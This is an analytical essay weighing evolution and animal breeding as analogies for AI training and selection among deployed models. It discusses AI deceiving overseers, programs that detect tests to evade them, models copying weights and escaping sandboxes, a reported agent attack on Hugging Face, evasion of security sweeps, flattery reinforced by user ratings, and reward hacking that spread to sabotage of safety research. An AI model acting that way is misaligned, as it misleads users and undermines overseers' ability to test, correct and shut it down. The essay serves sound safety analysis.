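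Childhood is an imperfect comparison too. Unlike a network, a child inherits a system of rewards that makes it care about company, approval and pain. A snake with human intelligence would probably not acquire human values just by attending a human school. Researchers disagree about how much of a person's character comes from this inheritance. Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), noted that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime a smaller role than he does, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. The original comparison with evolution fits better if evolution directly specified more of human motivation.

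### Whether the differences help

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they don't find the differences reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the narrow genome may be one reason humans are sometimes honest and friendly.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the advantage that early humans gained by seeming to be good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, and genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to get the same behaviour. Honesty may have developed similarly, because people had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. In their view, a neural network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound friendly in each situation without caring about anyone,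 just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

They offer this as a suspicion and acknowledge that biologists have no complete theory of how human friendship evolved. They also observe that most evolved species didn't turn out like humans. Male lions, for instance, often kill their rivals' cubs. If friendliness was rare even under natural selection, there is less reason to expect it from a different process.

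However, the suggestion also weakens the rest of their case. *IABIED Book Review*, a long review of the book, lists a preference for simple solutions among the causes of misaligned goals. Evolution gave humans simple aims, such as avoiding hunger and pain, instead of the more complicated aim of maximising fitness. If gradient descent has a weaker preference for simplicity than evolution, it should be less prone to replacing a complicated goal with simpler ones. This would make friendliness less likely but a faithful copy of the intended goal more likely, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

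Training also won't necessarily fill a model with separate patterns just because it has room for millions of them. The small models trained on keys and hammers, for example, mostly learned either one general habit of switching tools or nothing. Language models start reinforcement learning with a concept of honesty, so being honest may sometimes be the easiest way for them to seem honest, though it may not be if the scoring procedure rewards convincing lies.

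### Finer control

Gradient training also gives developers several kinds of control that evolution lacked:

- They adjust the weights, which affect behaviour much more directly than genes do.
- They can change a weight by any amount, whereas selection has to choose between existing versions of a gene.
- They get feedback after one episode instead of one generation.
- They can combine lessons from many episodes in one model, whereas sexual reproduction mixes the genes of only two parents at a time.
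- They can revise the data, rewards and methods when they notice a problem.
- They can train a model against opponents that try to trick it.
- They can read the reasoning that many models write before answering, although penalising bad reasoning too heavily may make it a less faithful record.
- They may eventually understand a network's internal workings well enough to check its aims.

Some human motives may be more robust than others because they evolved against opponents. Predators tried to kill early humans, and people today still avoid death in almost any setting. No animal survived by tricking humans into having fewer children, so the desire for children didn't evolve under that kind of pressure. Ideas that discourage having children are a partial counterexample, since they have long competed for people's attention without producing much resistance.

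The ability to revise training is probably the most important item on the list. If an AI under development sometimes attacked people, its developers could add thousands of examples in which attacking people is wrong. An animal breeder might have to wait dozens of generations for a mutation that reduced aggression to appear and spread, and that mutation might damage other parts of the brain.

A pessimist can answer that repeating a crude process faster doesn't make it precise, because developers would still be correcting behaviour without being able to see which motive they had created. The extra control therefore helps more if problems show up early and get worse slowly, since fast corrections could then keep pace with them over a wide range of conditions. It helps little against a motive that has no visible effect until the AI is too powerful to correct.

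### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw at least two conclusions from human evolution. The weaker one is that selecting for a behaviour doesn't determine the motive behind it. The stronger one, which needs several additional premises, is that the motives of trained AI systems will probably diverge badly from what their developers want.

| Premise | Weak conclusion | Strong conclusion | Support from human evolution |
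|---|---|---|---|
| Different motives can produce the same successful behaviour | Needed | Needed | A clear example |
| Training usually produces a motive other than the intended one | Not needed | Needed | One case, from a different process |
| Unintended motives usually lead to very bad results when the system has new options | Not needed | Needed | Mixed |
| Developers will fail to find and correct those motives in time | Not needed | Needed | None, since evolution had no developers |

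One example is enough to support the weak conclusion, which denies only that systems always come to want what their training favours. Byrnes rejects the larger analogy but calls evolution a perfectly fine example of this point. Experiments on AI independently support the conclusion. Alice and Bob earned their rewards with dispositions that led to different behaviour under a different label. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which an AI trained to collect a coin at the end of each game level kept running to the end after researchers had moved the coin.

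The support for the third premise is mixed because human motives have not been a disaster for human genes. People use contraception, but the population has grown from a few million foragers to more than eight billion. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects the connection between human motives and genetic success to end completely if people one day move their minds into computers and no longer need DNA. That is possible, but it is a prediction, so it can't serve as historical evidence about AI.

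Yudkowsky and Soares support the strong conclusion with more than the analogy. They add that some problems will be hard to spot or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built new AI systems. Rob Bensinger defends this part of the case in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects a superintelligent AI to have a mess of partly conflicting drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training. He argues that as its options widen, corrections that worked on weaker systems will fail in at least one way that matters. Similarly, giving a general only one new soldier a day doesn't prevent a coup, because the army eventually becomes large enough, and tests of the general's loyalty before then may be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

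William MacAskill, the philosopher whose review prompted the reply, doubts that anyone can be so confident. He considers an AI takeover a serious risk and estimates its probability at 1–10%. But he sees no good argument that all the available safety work, including work done with AI's help, will be insufficient. The two men disagree mainly about the third and fourth premises, and what happened to early humans provides little evidence about either.

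Even for the second premise, one case leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose some unknown share of training processes produce the wrong motive, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before any evidence, and human evolution is a randomly chosen example of those processes. After one failure in one trial, the best estimate of the share is two-thirds, but the 95% range runs from about 16% to 99%. If AI training is a different sort of process, as Pope argues, the range should be wider still.

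Many optimists, who think AI training usually works, would also have predicted that humans would end up wanting things other than genetic fitness, since early humans had no concept of it and nobody was there to correct them. Suppose the pessimist's theory gave this outcome a 90% chance and the optimist's theory gave it 70%. The human case should then move someone who began undecided only from 50% to 56% in favour of pessimism.

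## Animal breeding as evidence about selected traits

Human evolution is a single case, and nobody chose which traits it favoured. In animal breeding, there are many cases in which people chose the traits to select for, kept records and sometimes kept an unselected group for comparison. This evidence is about populations changing over generations, so the closest match in AI is a series of models in which developers build each new model from the best of the previous generation. It is less comparable to dispositions within a single network.

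### Predicting the response to selection

Breeders predict the change in one generation with a short formula, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average. R is the response, the amount by which their offspring exceed that same average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. If the parents are 10 eggs a year above average and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring will be about 3 eggs above average. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like better conditions or luck, which they don't pass on. In the Price equation, the selection term is +10 and the transmission term is −7.

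For whole training runs, a lucky random seed is like the parents' luck in breeding. Copying the weights keeps the benefit, but training again with a new seed doesn't.

Selection also changes traits that the breeder ignores. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for this correlated response:

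CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is the selection differential measured in standard deviations. The square roots of the two traits' heritabilities are h₁ and h₂, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the trait the breeder ignores. With an intensity of 1.4 (about what a breeder gets by keeping the best fifth), square roots of 0.6 and 0.5, a genetic correlation of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10, the result is

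1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × 10 = −1.26

The selected trait rises by about half a standard deviation per generation, while the ignored trait falls by about an eighth of one. The ignored trait would fall by 12.6 over ten generations if none of the numbers changed.

A genetic correlation between two traits can arise from pleiotropy, in which one gene affects both traits, or from linkage, in which separate genes lie so close together on a chromosome that offspring tend to inherit them together. Rauw and colleagues warn that estimates of these correlations are rarely precise and can differ between populations of the same species.

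The correlation a farmer sees in the herd can also be misleading, because it mixes genetic and environmental causes. Suppose good feeding improves both traits in the example, giving an environmental correlation of +0.3. The genetic part of the visible correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.3), or −0.09. The environmental part is 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.3, or about +0.21, where 0.8 and 0.87 are the square roots of the shares of variation that aren't genetic. The visible correlation is therefore about +0.12. The farmer would see that animals with more of one trait tended to have more of the other, but selecting for one would still make the other worse.

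### Side effects of selection for yield

Selection for production has worked very well. In the 1960s, Dutch broilers (chickens raised for meat) weighed 1,250 grams at 59 days old. By 1996, they weighed 1,900 grams at 44 days. Dutch dairy cows gave 4,029 kilograms of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 in 1996. Better feeding and management contributed, but Rauw and colleagues cite an estimate that genetic selection accounted for 85–90% of the increase in broilers' weight.

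Their review covers more than 100 references on what else changed. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Animals and what breeders selected | Trait that they did not select | Selected animals | Comparison animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial broilers, fast growth | Deaths by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Commercial broilers, fast growth | A disorder of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys, weight at 16 weeks | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
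| Broiler breeders, high or low weight | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Boars, lean growth | Weak hind legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Dairy cows, milk yield | Days from calving to conception | 217 | 74 |

These comparisons vary in quality. The commercial broilers and their comparison flock came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap. The result for dairy cows comes from only 20 animals, and a 16-year experiment with far more cows found no significant difference between its lines in how this interval changed. Estimates of the genetic correlation between milk yield and the interval range from 0.15 to 0.68. Some side effects were favourable. Cows with genes for high yield seemed less prone to ovarian cysts, though more prone to udder infections and leg problems.

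Still, selection often has harmful side effects, and how often depends on the trait breeders select. Eisen (2007) cites a survey of selection experiments on poultry and rodents. About 90% of the experiments that selected for body mass or growth rate reduced fitness, increased body fat or did both, while only 15% of those that selected for feed efficiency had an unfavourable result.

One experiment on chickens shows how selection for a physical trait can change behaviour. Researchers bred one line for high body weight and another for low, then force-fed newly hatched chicks to measure how much more they could eat. Chicks from the light line could take 150% more than they ate by choice, while chicks from the heavy line could take no more. Damaging the part of the brain that controls appetite made light hens obese but did not have this effect on heavy ones. Selection for high weight seems to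 have worked partly by breaking the mechanism that makes a chicken feel full. Weight records alone could not have distinguished this change from better digestion, which the heavy line also had.

A common explanation for such side effects is that an animal's resources are limited. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* calls this resource allocation theory. A cow that puts more energy into milk has less for fertility, movement and fighting disease. More feed can postpone the problem until some other resource runs out. A neural network doesn't divide a daily supply of energy among its skills, so this explanation gives no reason to expect that training a model to write better code will make it less honest.

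The choice of what to measure carries over better to AI training. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes how growth in livestock improved quickly because it is easy to record and fairly heritable, while traits that were costly to record, including many related to health, got less attention. Inbreeding made matters worse in some species. Artificial insemination let breeders use a few outstanding males very widely, which also spread those males' genetic defects. The nearest equivalent in AI is a fault in a base model that developers use to make many other models.

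Dairy breeders had been raising milk yields for decades before they responded to the damage to fertility. According to the textbook site Groen Kennisnet, fertility problems in dairy cows became apparent around 2000, and breeders then moved some of the selection pressure from milk to other traits.

### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

The side effects in livestock came from what breeders measured. It also matters whether they measure individual animals or groups. Hens are a clear example because they can injure or kill their cage-mates.

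Suppose nine hens share a cage, and one lays 10 more eggs than average because she drives the others away from the food, while each of the other eight lays 2 fewer. Her own record is +10 eggs, but her effect on the cage is 10 − (8 × 2), or −6. A breeder who ranks individual hens will keep her, but one who ranks cages will tend to reject her family. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls a gene's influence on the animal's own performance a direct effect and its influence on companions an associative effect. A hen's own record leaves out her associative effect.

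*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a selection experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Muir housed each cock's daughters together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

| Selected hens in shared cages | Start of comparison | End of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
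| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are from the second and sixth generations, and most of the improvement in survival had come by the third. Average survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. In the sixth generation, the selected hens survived in groups about as well as the unselected control hens did alone, 9.1% of which died. Muir suggests that farmers might no longer need to trim these birds' beaks, a common way of limiting injuries from pecking.

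The experiment had no line selected on individual records, so it can't show how much worse that method would have done. Experiments on other species have made that comparison. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock* describes an experiment in which flour beetle populations grew or shrank under group selection but did not respond to individual selection. Leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis* also responded only to group selection. According to the review, these results suggest that genes which helped an individual tended to hold back its neighbours.

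The lesson applies to AI training when several copies of a model work together. If each copy is rewarded for its own output, training can strengthen a habit of taking shared computing time or leaving difficult work to the others. Using the same weights for every copy doesn't automatically prevent this, because a simple algorithm reinforces each copy's actions based on that copy's reward and ignores losses to the others. A reward for the whole team would include those losses, but it would also reward copies that did nothing useful, so the algorithm would need more attempts to identify which actions helped.

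### The farm foxes

The best-known experiment on the side effects of selection began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut soon became the lead researcher. Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting only for tameness would also produce other traits common in domestic animals (Dugatkin, 2018). He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully to a hand in their cage.

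Within about ten generations, some foxes sought human attention. Some also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome, and many took the foxes as proof that selection for tameness causes it. On that view, the white patches are a correlated response. *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2021) defends one proposed mechanism, which involves a group of cells in the embryo that contributes to many parts of the body.

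In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the late nineteenth century and deliberately selected for white markings. A photograph from 1922 shows a fox sitting calmly in a man's arms. The friendliness and the white patches both existed before the Siberian experiment, so Belyaev was selecting from standing variation, which helps explain why the foxes changed so quickly. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few bred, and he gave up.

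Lord and colleagues propose three tests for a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait must appear or spread quickly when selection begins, be more common in the selected population than in the unselected one, and, within the selected population, be more common in tamer animals. None of the fox traits passed all three. White patches occurred in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%, but nobody had shown that the foxes with these traits were tamer. Ears that stayed floppy unusually long were very rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Both populations were also small, so drift could have produced even large differences between them.

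Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, replied that the critique had evaluated the syndrome inadequately, and Trut and colleagues also responded. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, held that the hypothesis was attractive but still needed evidence. Wright and colleagues argued in *Defining the domestication syndrome* that the three tests are too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of traits, but they agreed that there is little evidence that pleiotropy causes the pattern. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many comparisons between domestic and wild animals use the wrong wild animal. For example, researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses.

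A later study of fox skulls partly supports the critics. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found larger differences between wild and farmed foxes than between the tame and unselected farm lines, although its samples were small. The breeding experiment is still good evidence that selection can make a population tamer within a few generations, but much weaker evidence that selecting for tameness also produces the other traits.

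### The argument from dogs

Dogs are the main example for people who think breeding gives more hope about AI than human evolution does. They argue that breeders decide where their animals live and which ones reproduce, just as developers choose the training data and the reward, whereas no one made such choices in natural selection. Breeders wanted sheepdogs to herd sheep, so it would be odd to call one a failure for not trying to maximise its number of descendants. By the same reasoning, training should be judged by whether a model behaves as its developers wanted, and the model's failure to pursue reward in every possible setting is little evidence about whether training worked.

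Dogs have done fairly well by that standard. Most get along with people, and the breeds that attack without provocation were mostly bred for aggression. Defenders of the comparison add that gradient descent gives developers finer control than breeders have. A language model also has a concept of an ideal companion, which a dog's genome lacks, and can describe it in detail. Training may be able to connect that concept to the model's behavior.

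Defenders of the analogy concede that a model can understand what people want without acting on it, and that developers can reward the wrong thing, as when a chatbot learns to flatter a distressed user because users enjoy flattery. They also concede that even a dog with superhuman intelligence might be dangerous, because it might replace its owners with better ones or build a world that suits dogs and leaves little room for people. Networks sometimes generalise in ways that have no obvious parallel in dogs or humans, so defenders accept that no analogy can replace experiments on the networks themselves.

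Control over the selection standard helps only with the traits that the standard includes. Broiler breeders controlled both the environment and the standard, and they still produced birds that couldn't tell when they were full. The example of dogs is reassuring largely because people cared about how dogs treated them and could see it every day. A developer who rewards a model for finished work may be closer to the broiler breeder than to the owner of a family dog.

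Dogs were also easier to judge than AI models are. People watched them for years in the homes and fields where they would live, and a dog with a bad temper could do only limited damage before its owner stopped it from breeding. Developers test a model much more briefly, often on artificial tasks that the model may recognise as tests. The good behaviour of dogs is evidence about animals that remained weaker than the people who bred them and depended on those people for food.

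A commenter on the forum post *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* objects more generally that anyone who knows even a little about deep learning should rely on that knowledge instead of an analogy with evolution, and that brains would be a closer analogy anyway. This objection also applies to the analogy with breeding when the question is about gradient updates, which researchers can study directly. It is weaker when developers choose among finished models, because they are then doing much the same thing as breeders.

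### Which lessons apply to networks

The dog and broiler examples are consistent with the prediction that selecting for a measured trait improves it and may worsen traits that aren't measured. This requires only that the measured trait share a cause with another trait, and the cause doesn't have to be genetic. Neural networks also meet this condition. For example, training a model to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research.

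The size and direction of the side effects in animals depend on genes. A genetic correlation of −0.3 between growth and health describes how genes affect both traits in one population. A network's side effects come instead from internal representations that different behaviours share, so figures from cows or chickens can't be used to predict whether rewarding persistence will make a model less honest. Even within one network, the effect can change with training conditions, since the cheating did much less harm to the model's other behaviour when the instructions permitted it.

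Developers have to measure these effects, and the dispute over the foxes suggests how. To test whether rewarding persistence causes dishonesty, they could:

- test the base model and several saved copies from the training run, to see whether the dishonesty was there before the rewards began;
- compare several trained models with control models that had the same amount of training without the reward for persistence, since a difference between two single runs could be chance;
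- check whether the trained models that became most persistent also became most dishonest.

Developers can keep an exact copy of the starting model and repeat the experiment from it under a different rule, which Belyaev could not do with his foxes of 1959.

Breeders usually correct for a neglected trait by adding it to the standard, but this is harder to do when training AI models. Muir could measure survival by counting dead hens, and hens can't learn to fake survival. Honesty is much harder to score, and a model trained on an imperfect score for it may learn to score well without being honest.

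## Selection among deployed AI systems

After a company releases a model, its customers help decide which models succeed. They can switch to a rival's product, and the company considers what they liked when it plans the next version. Selection then acts on successive generations of models, and many of the people doing the selecting are unaware of it.

### Who selects and what they copy

Users rate individual answers and choose between products. Developers decide which versions to keep online and which to build on. Rivals imitate popular features or train their own models on text generated by a successful model. When a model's weights are public, anyone can modify them.

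When a chatbot gains a million users, the company runs more copies of the same weights. The copies are identical and have no altered descendants, so the model becomes more common without starting a lineage. As with training runs, its success affects later models only through what they inherit, which here includes user ratings and ideas that other companies borrow. A very popular model may therefore have little influence on later models, while a little-known one may become the base for hundreds of others.

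### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will eventually produce selfish AI systems. He expects systems to vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things, later systems to resemble earlier ones because developers copy what works, and some systems to spread further than others. Lewontin's conditions would then hold even if no AI reproduces by itself. Web browsers don't reproduce either, but Chrome gained users while Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

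To show which traits spread, Hendrycks compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and a system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

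Competition also makes it harder for people to select against these traits. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so it may stop checking after months without a serious mistake. If AI systems later design their own successors, a human lifetime could contain millions of AI generations. Animals sometimes evolve to help relatives or partners who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect humans from AI systems that no longer needed them. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

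Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems. This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less informative. Accounting software that replaces clerks is selfish in this sense, but that gives no reason to think it would resist being switched off.

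The advantage of breaking rules also depends on enforcement. If an illegal shortcut earns a company $10 million and getting caught costs it $100 million, the shortcut pays on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Competition favours the law-breaking AI below that threshold and the law-abiding AI above it.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that selection will occur, then predicts its results from what blind selection does to wild animals. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, but people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. The more that intelligent designers direct the process, by choosing both the variants and the survivors,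 the less reason there is to expect it to produce the traits of wild animals.

One proposed test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Today's AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted other models and copied itself. House cats are less domesticated than AI systems, since most cats choose their own mates. The danger sign is an AI that "goes feral" by copying itself without human supervision.

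Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, and those systems would be domesticated as long as people controlled their reproduction. Breeders also make mistakes when they don't understand the biology. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeding, which has sometimes reactivated dormant genes and produced poisonous varieties, and they accept that developers' poor understanding of neural networks creates a similar problem.

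They use aviation to show that market competition can also favour safety. Passengers care about crashes, and airlines that neglect safety can lose customers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But customers can't punish bad advice from an agreeable chatbot as reliably as they punish unsafe flying, because everyone can see that a plane has crashed, while someone who gets bad advice may never find out.

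A more direct objection is that an intelligent AI could work out what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively.

Deception can evolve without any prior aim, so the charge of circularity is too strong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying programs. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. The programs had no motives to hide, but they evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, so they passed the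 test and went on reproducing quickly outside it. The demand for a gradual build-up is more reasonable, although such a build-up occurred in Ofria's programs while he was trying to prevent it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper describes the danger as closer and discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

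In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports examples from Müller and colleagues. Tierra, a simulation of evolution, is an ecosystem confined to a computer. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve even though nobody selects them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Because the agents also get better at modifying agents, Müller and colleagues think the method is moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the method is still a form of breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

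Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. According to him, Müller and colleagues, unlike Hendrycks, do not claim that AI systems are already evolving in this way. The two sides disagree about how much protection breeding gives and how close AI systems are to forming an ecosystem.

Müller and colleagues think domestic animals give false reassurance about AI. Farmers selected for milk, meat or coat colour, which didn't affect their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Boudry points out that decades of selection for better play haven't made chess computers harder to control. The comparison shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the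 internet, because a chess computer can only choose chess moves.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. They think that so many independent selectors resemble an ecology more than a farm. Boudry compares the selectors to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan, and argues that their different tastes make it less likely that every AI will evolve in the same direction. This works only where tastes differ, so if nearly all users like flattery, having more users won't protect against it.

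Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders always worked this way until recently.

### What customers reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model praise users excessively and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the reward signal that kept flattery in check. A trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery.

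Users' preferences influenced this model twice, first by strengthening agreeable responses in training and then by favouring the new version in the trial. The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view, since people noticed the fault and removed the update. But the update also increased a trait that no developer had chosen and that users may not have realised they were rewarding, much as in Darwin's unconscious selection.

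*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of AI responses and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants talked to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and were more willing to use the model again.

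A company competing for customers would measure people's stated willingness to use a model again, although that isn't the same as paying for it. Price, speed and accuracy also influence what people buy. The complaints about GPT-4o suggest that obvious flattery can put people off, so customers may select for agreement that they don't recognise as flattery.

Large user trials can make this selection very efficient. Suppose a company compares two versions that differ only in how much they flatter, and users prefer the more flattering one 52% of the time. The flattering version wins about 65% of trials with 100 comparisons, and almost every trial with 10,000. If the company repeats the trial with each release and builds on the winner, many small increases in flattery could add up to one it would have rejected if it had come all at once. To prevent this, the company can measure flattery separately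 and compare each version with a much older one as well as the previous one.

Boudry argues that when people select AI for engagement, any harm comes from human intentions such as profit, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. The comparison fits GPT-4o less well than it fits a company that knowingly makes its chatbot addictive, because OpenAI controlled which version it released but didn't intend the flattery. Control over reproduction therefore doesn't guarantee control over every trait that spreads. Boudry is right, though, that calling the flattery "selfish" adds little to the explanation that users liked it.

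GPT-4o also complicates his claim that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company also said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the personality of later models.

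GPT-4o's behaviour towards users therefore affected how long it lasted and what its successors were like. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that a system can survive longer if people depend on it. But the protests delayed GPT-4o's removal by only about six months, and they don't show that the model wanted to survive or tried to cause the protests.

Boudry also argues that companies retrain models that deceive people, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. He quotes Will Rinehart's view that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. The better scores are encouraging as long as the models also behave well when they don't think they are being tested.

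### Whether any system controls its own copying

Customers can make a trait more common, but companies decide which models to run. To become feral, an AI would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start a copy and keep it running without permission. Most users of commercial models never have access to the weights, and neither does the model during ordinary use. For a feral population to evolve, the copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

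The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured several of these skills separately, such as acquiring computing resources and copying weights to another machine. By 2025, leading models succeeded at many such tasks that almost all models had failed two years earlier. The tests took place in simplified, controlled environments, where nobody was trying to find the copies and shut them down. The results are evidence that models are becoming more capable, but not that a self-sustaining population exists outside the laboratory.

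Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and another in which models exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it could allow an ecosystem to begin.

A commenter on Boudry's essay cites the July 2026 attack on the platform Hugging Face as evidence that the boundary between domestic and feral AI has collapsed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the platform without human direction. According to the commenter, they also stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. But escape is only one step towards reproduction, and no deployed system is known to sustain a line of descendants without people's help.

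*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped domestication, shows that domestication isn't always permanent. But a commenter on Boudry's earlier essay points out that feral dogs still have many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. A feral AI descended from an obliging chatbot might similarly keep some of the chatbot's habits at first.

Attempts to remove uncontrolled copies of an AI system could change which traits spread. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies are better at hiding, and each security sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The first sweep leaves about 10 ordinary copies and 5 evasive ones, raising the evasive share from 1% to 34%. If each survivor becomes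 ten copies before the next sweep, that sweep leaves about 1 ordinary copy and 25 evasive ones, and the evasive group continues to grow fivefold every round.

However, defenders could eliminate the copies without catching every one in each sweep. If each sweep also removed more than 90% of the evasive copies, both groups would eventually disappear, even as the evasive share rose. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has permanently won after decades. That comparison is less reassuring if AI systems can find new ways to hide faster than people can detect them.

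Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. In their example, the key measure is how many surviving copies each copy leaves after a full round of copying and removal. A type can spread only if this number is above 1. It is 0.1 for the ordinary type and 5 for the evasive type.
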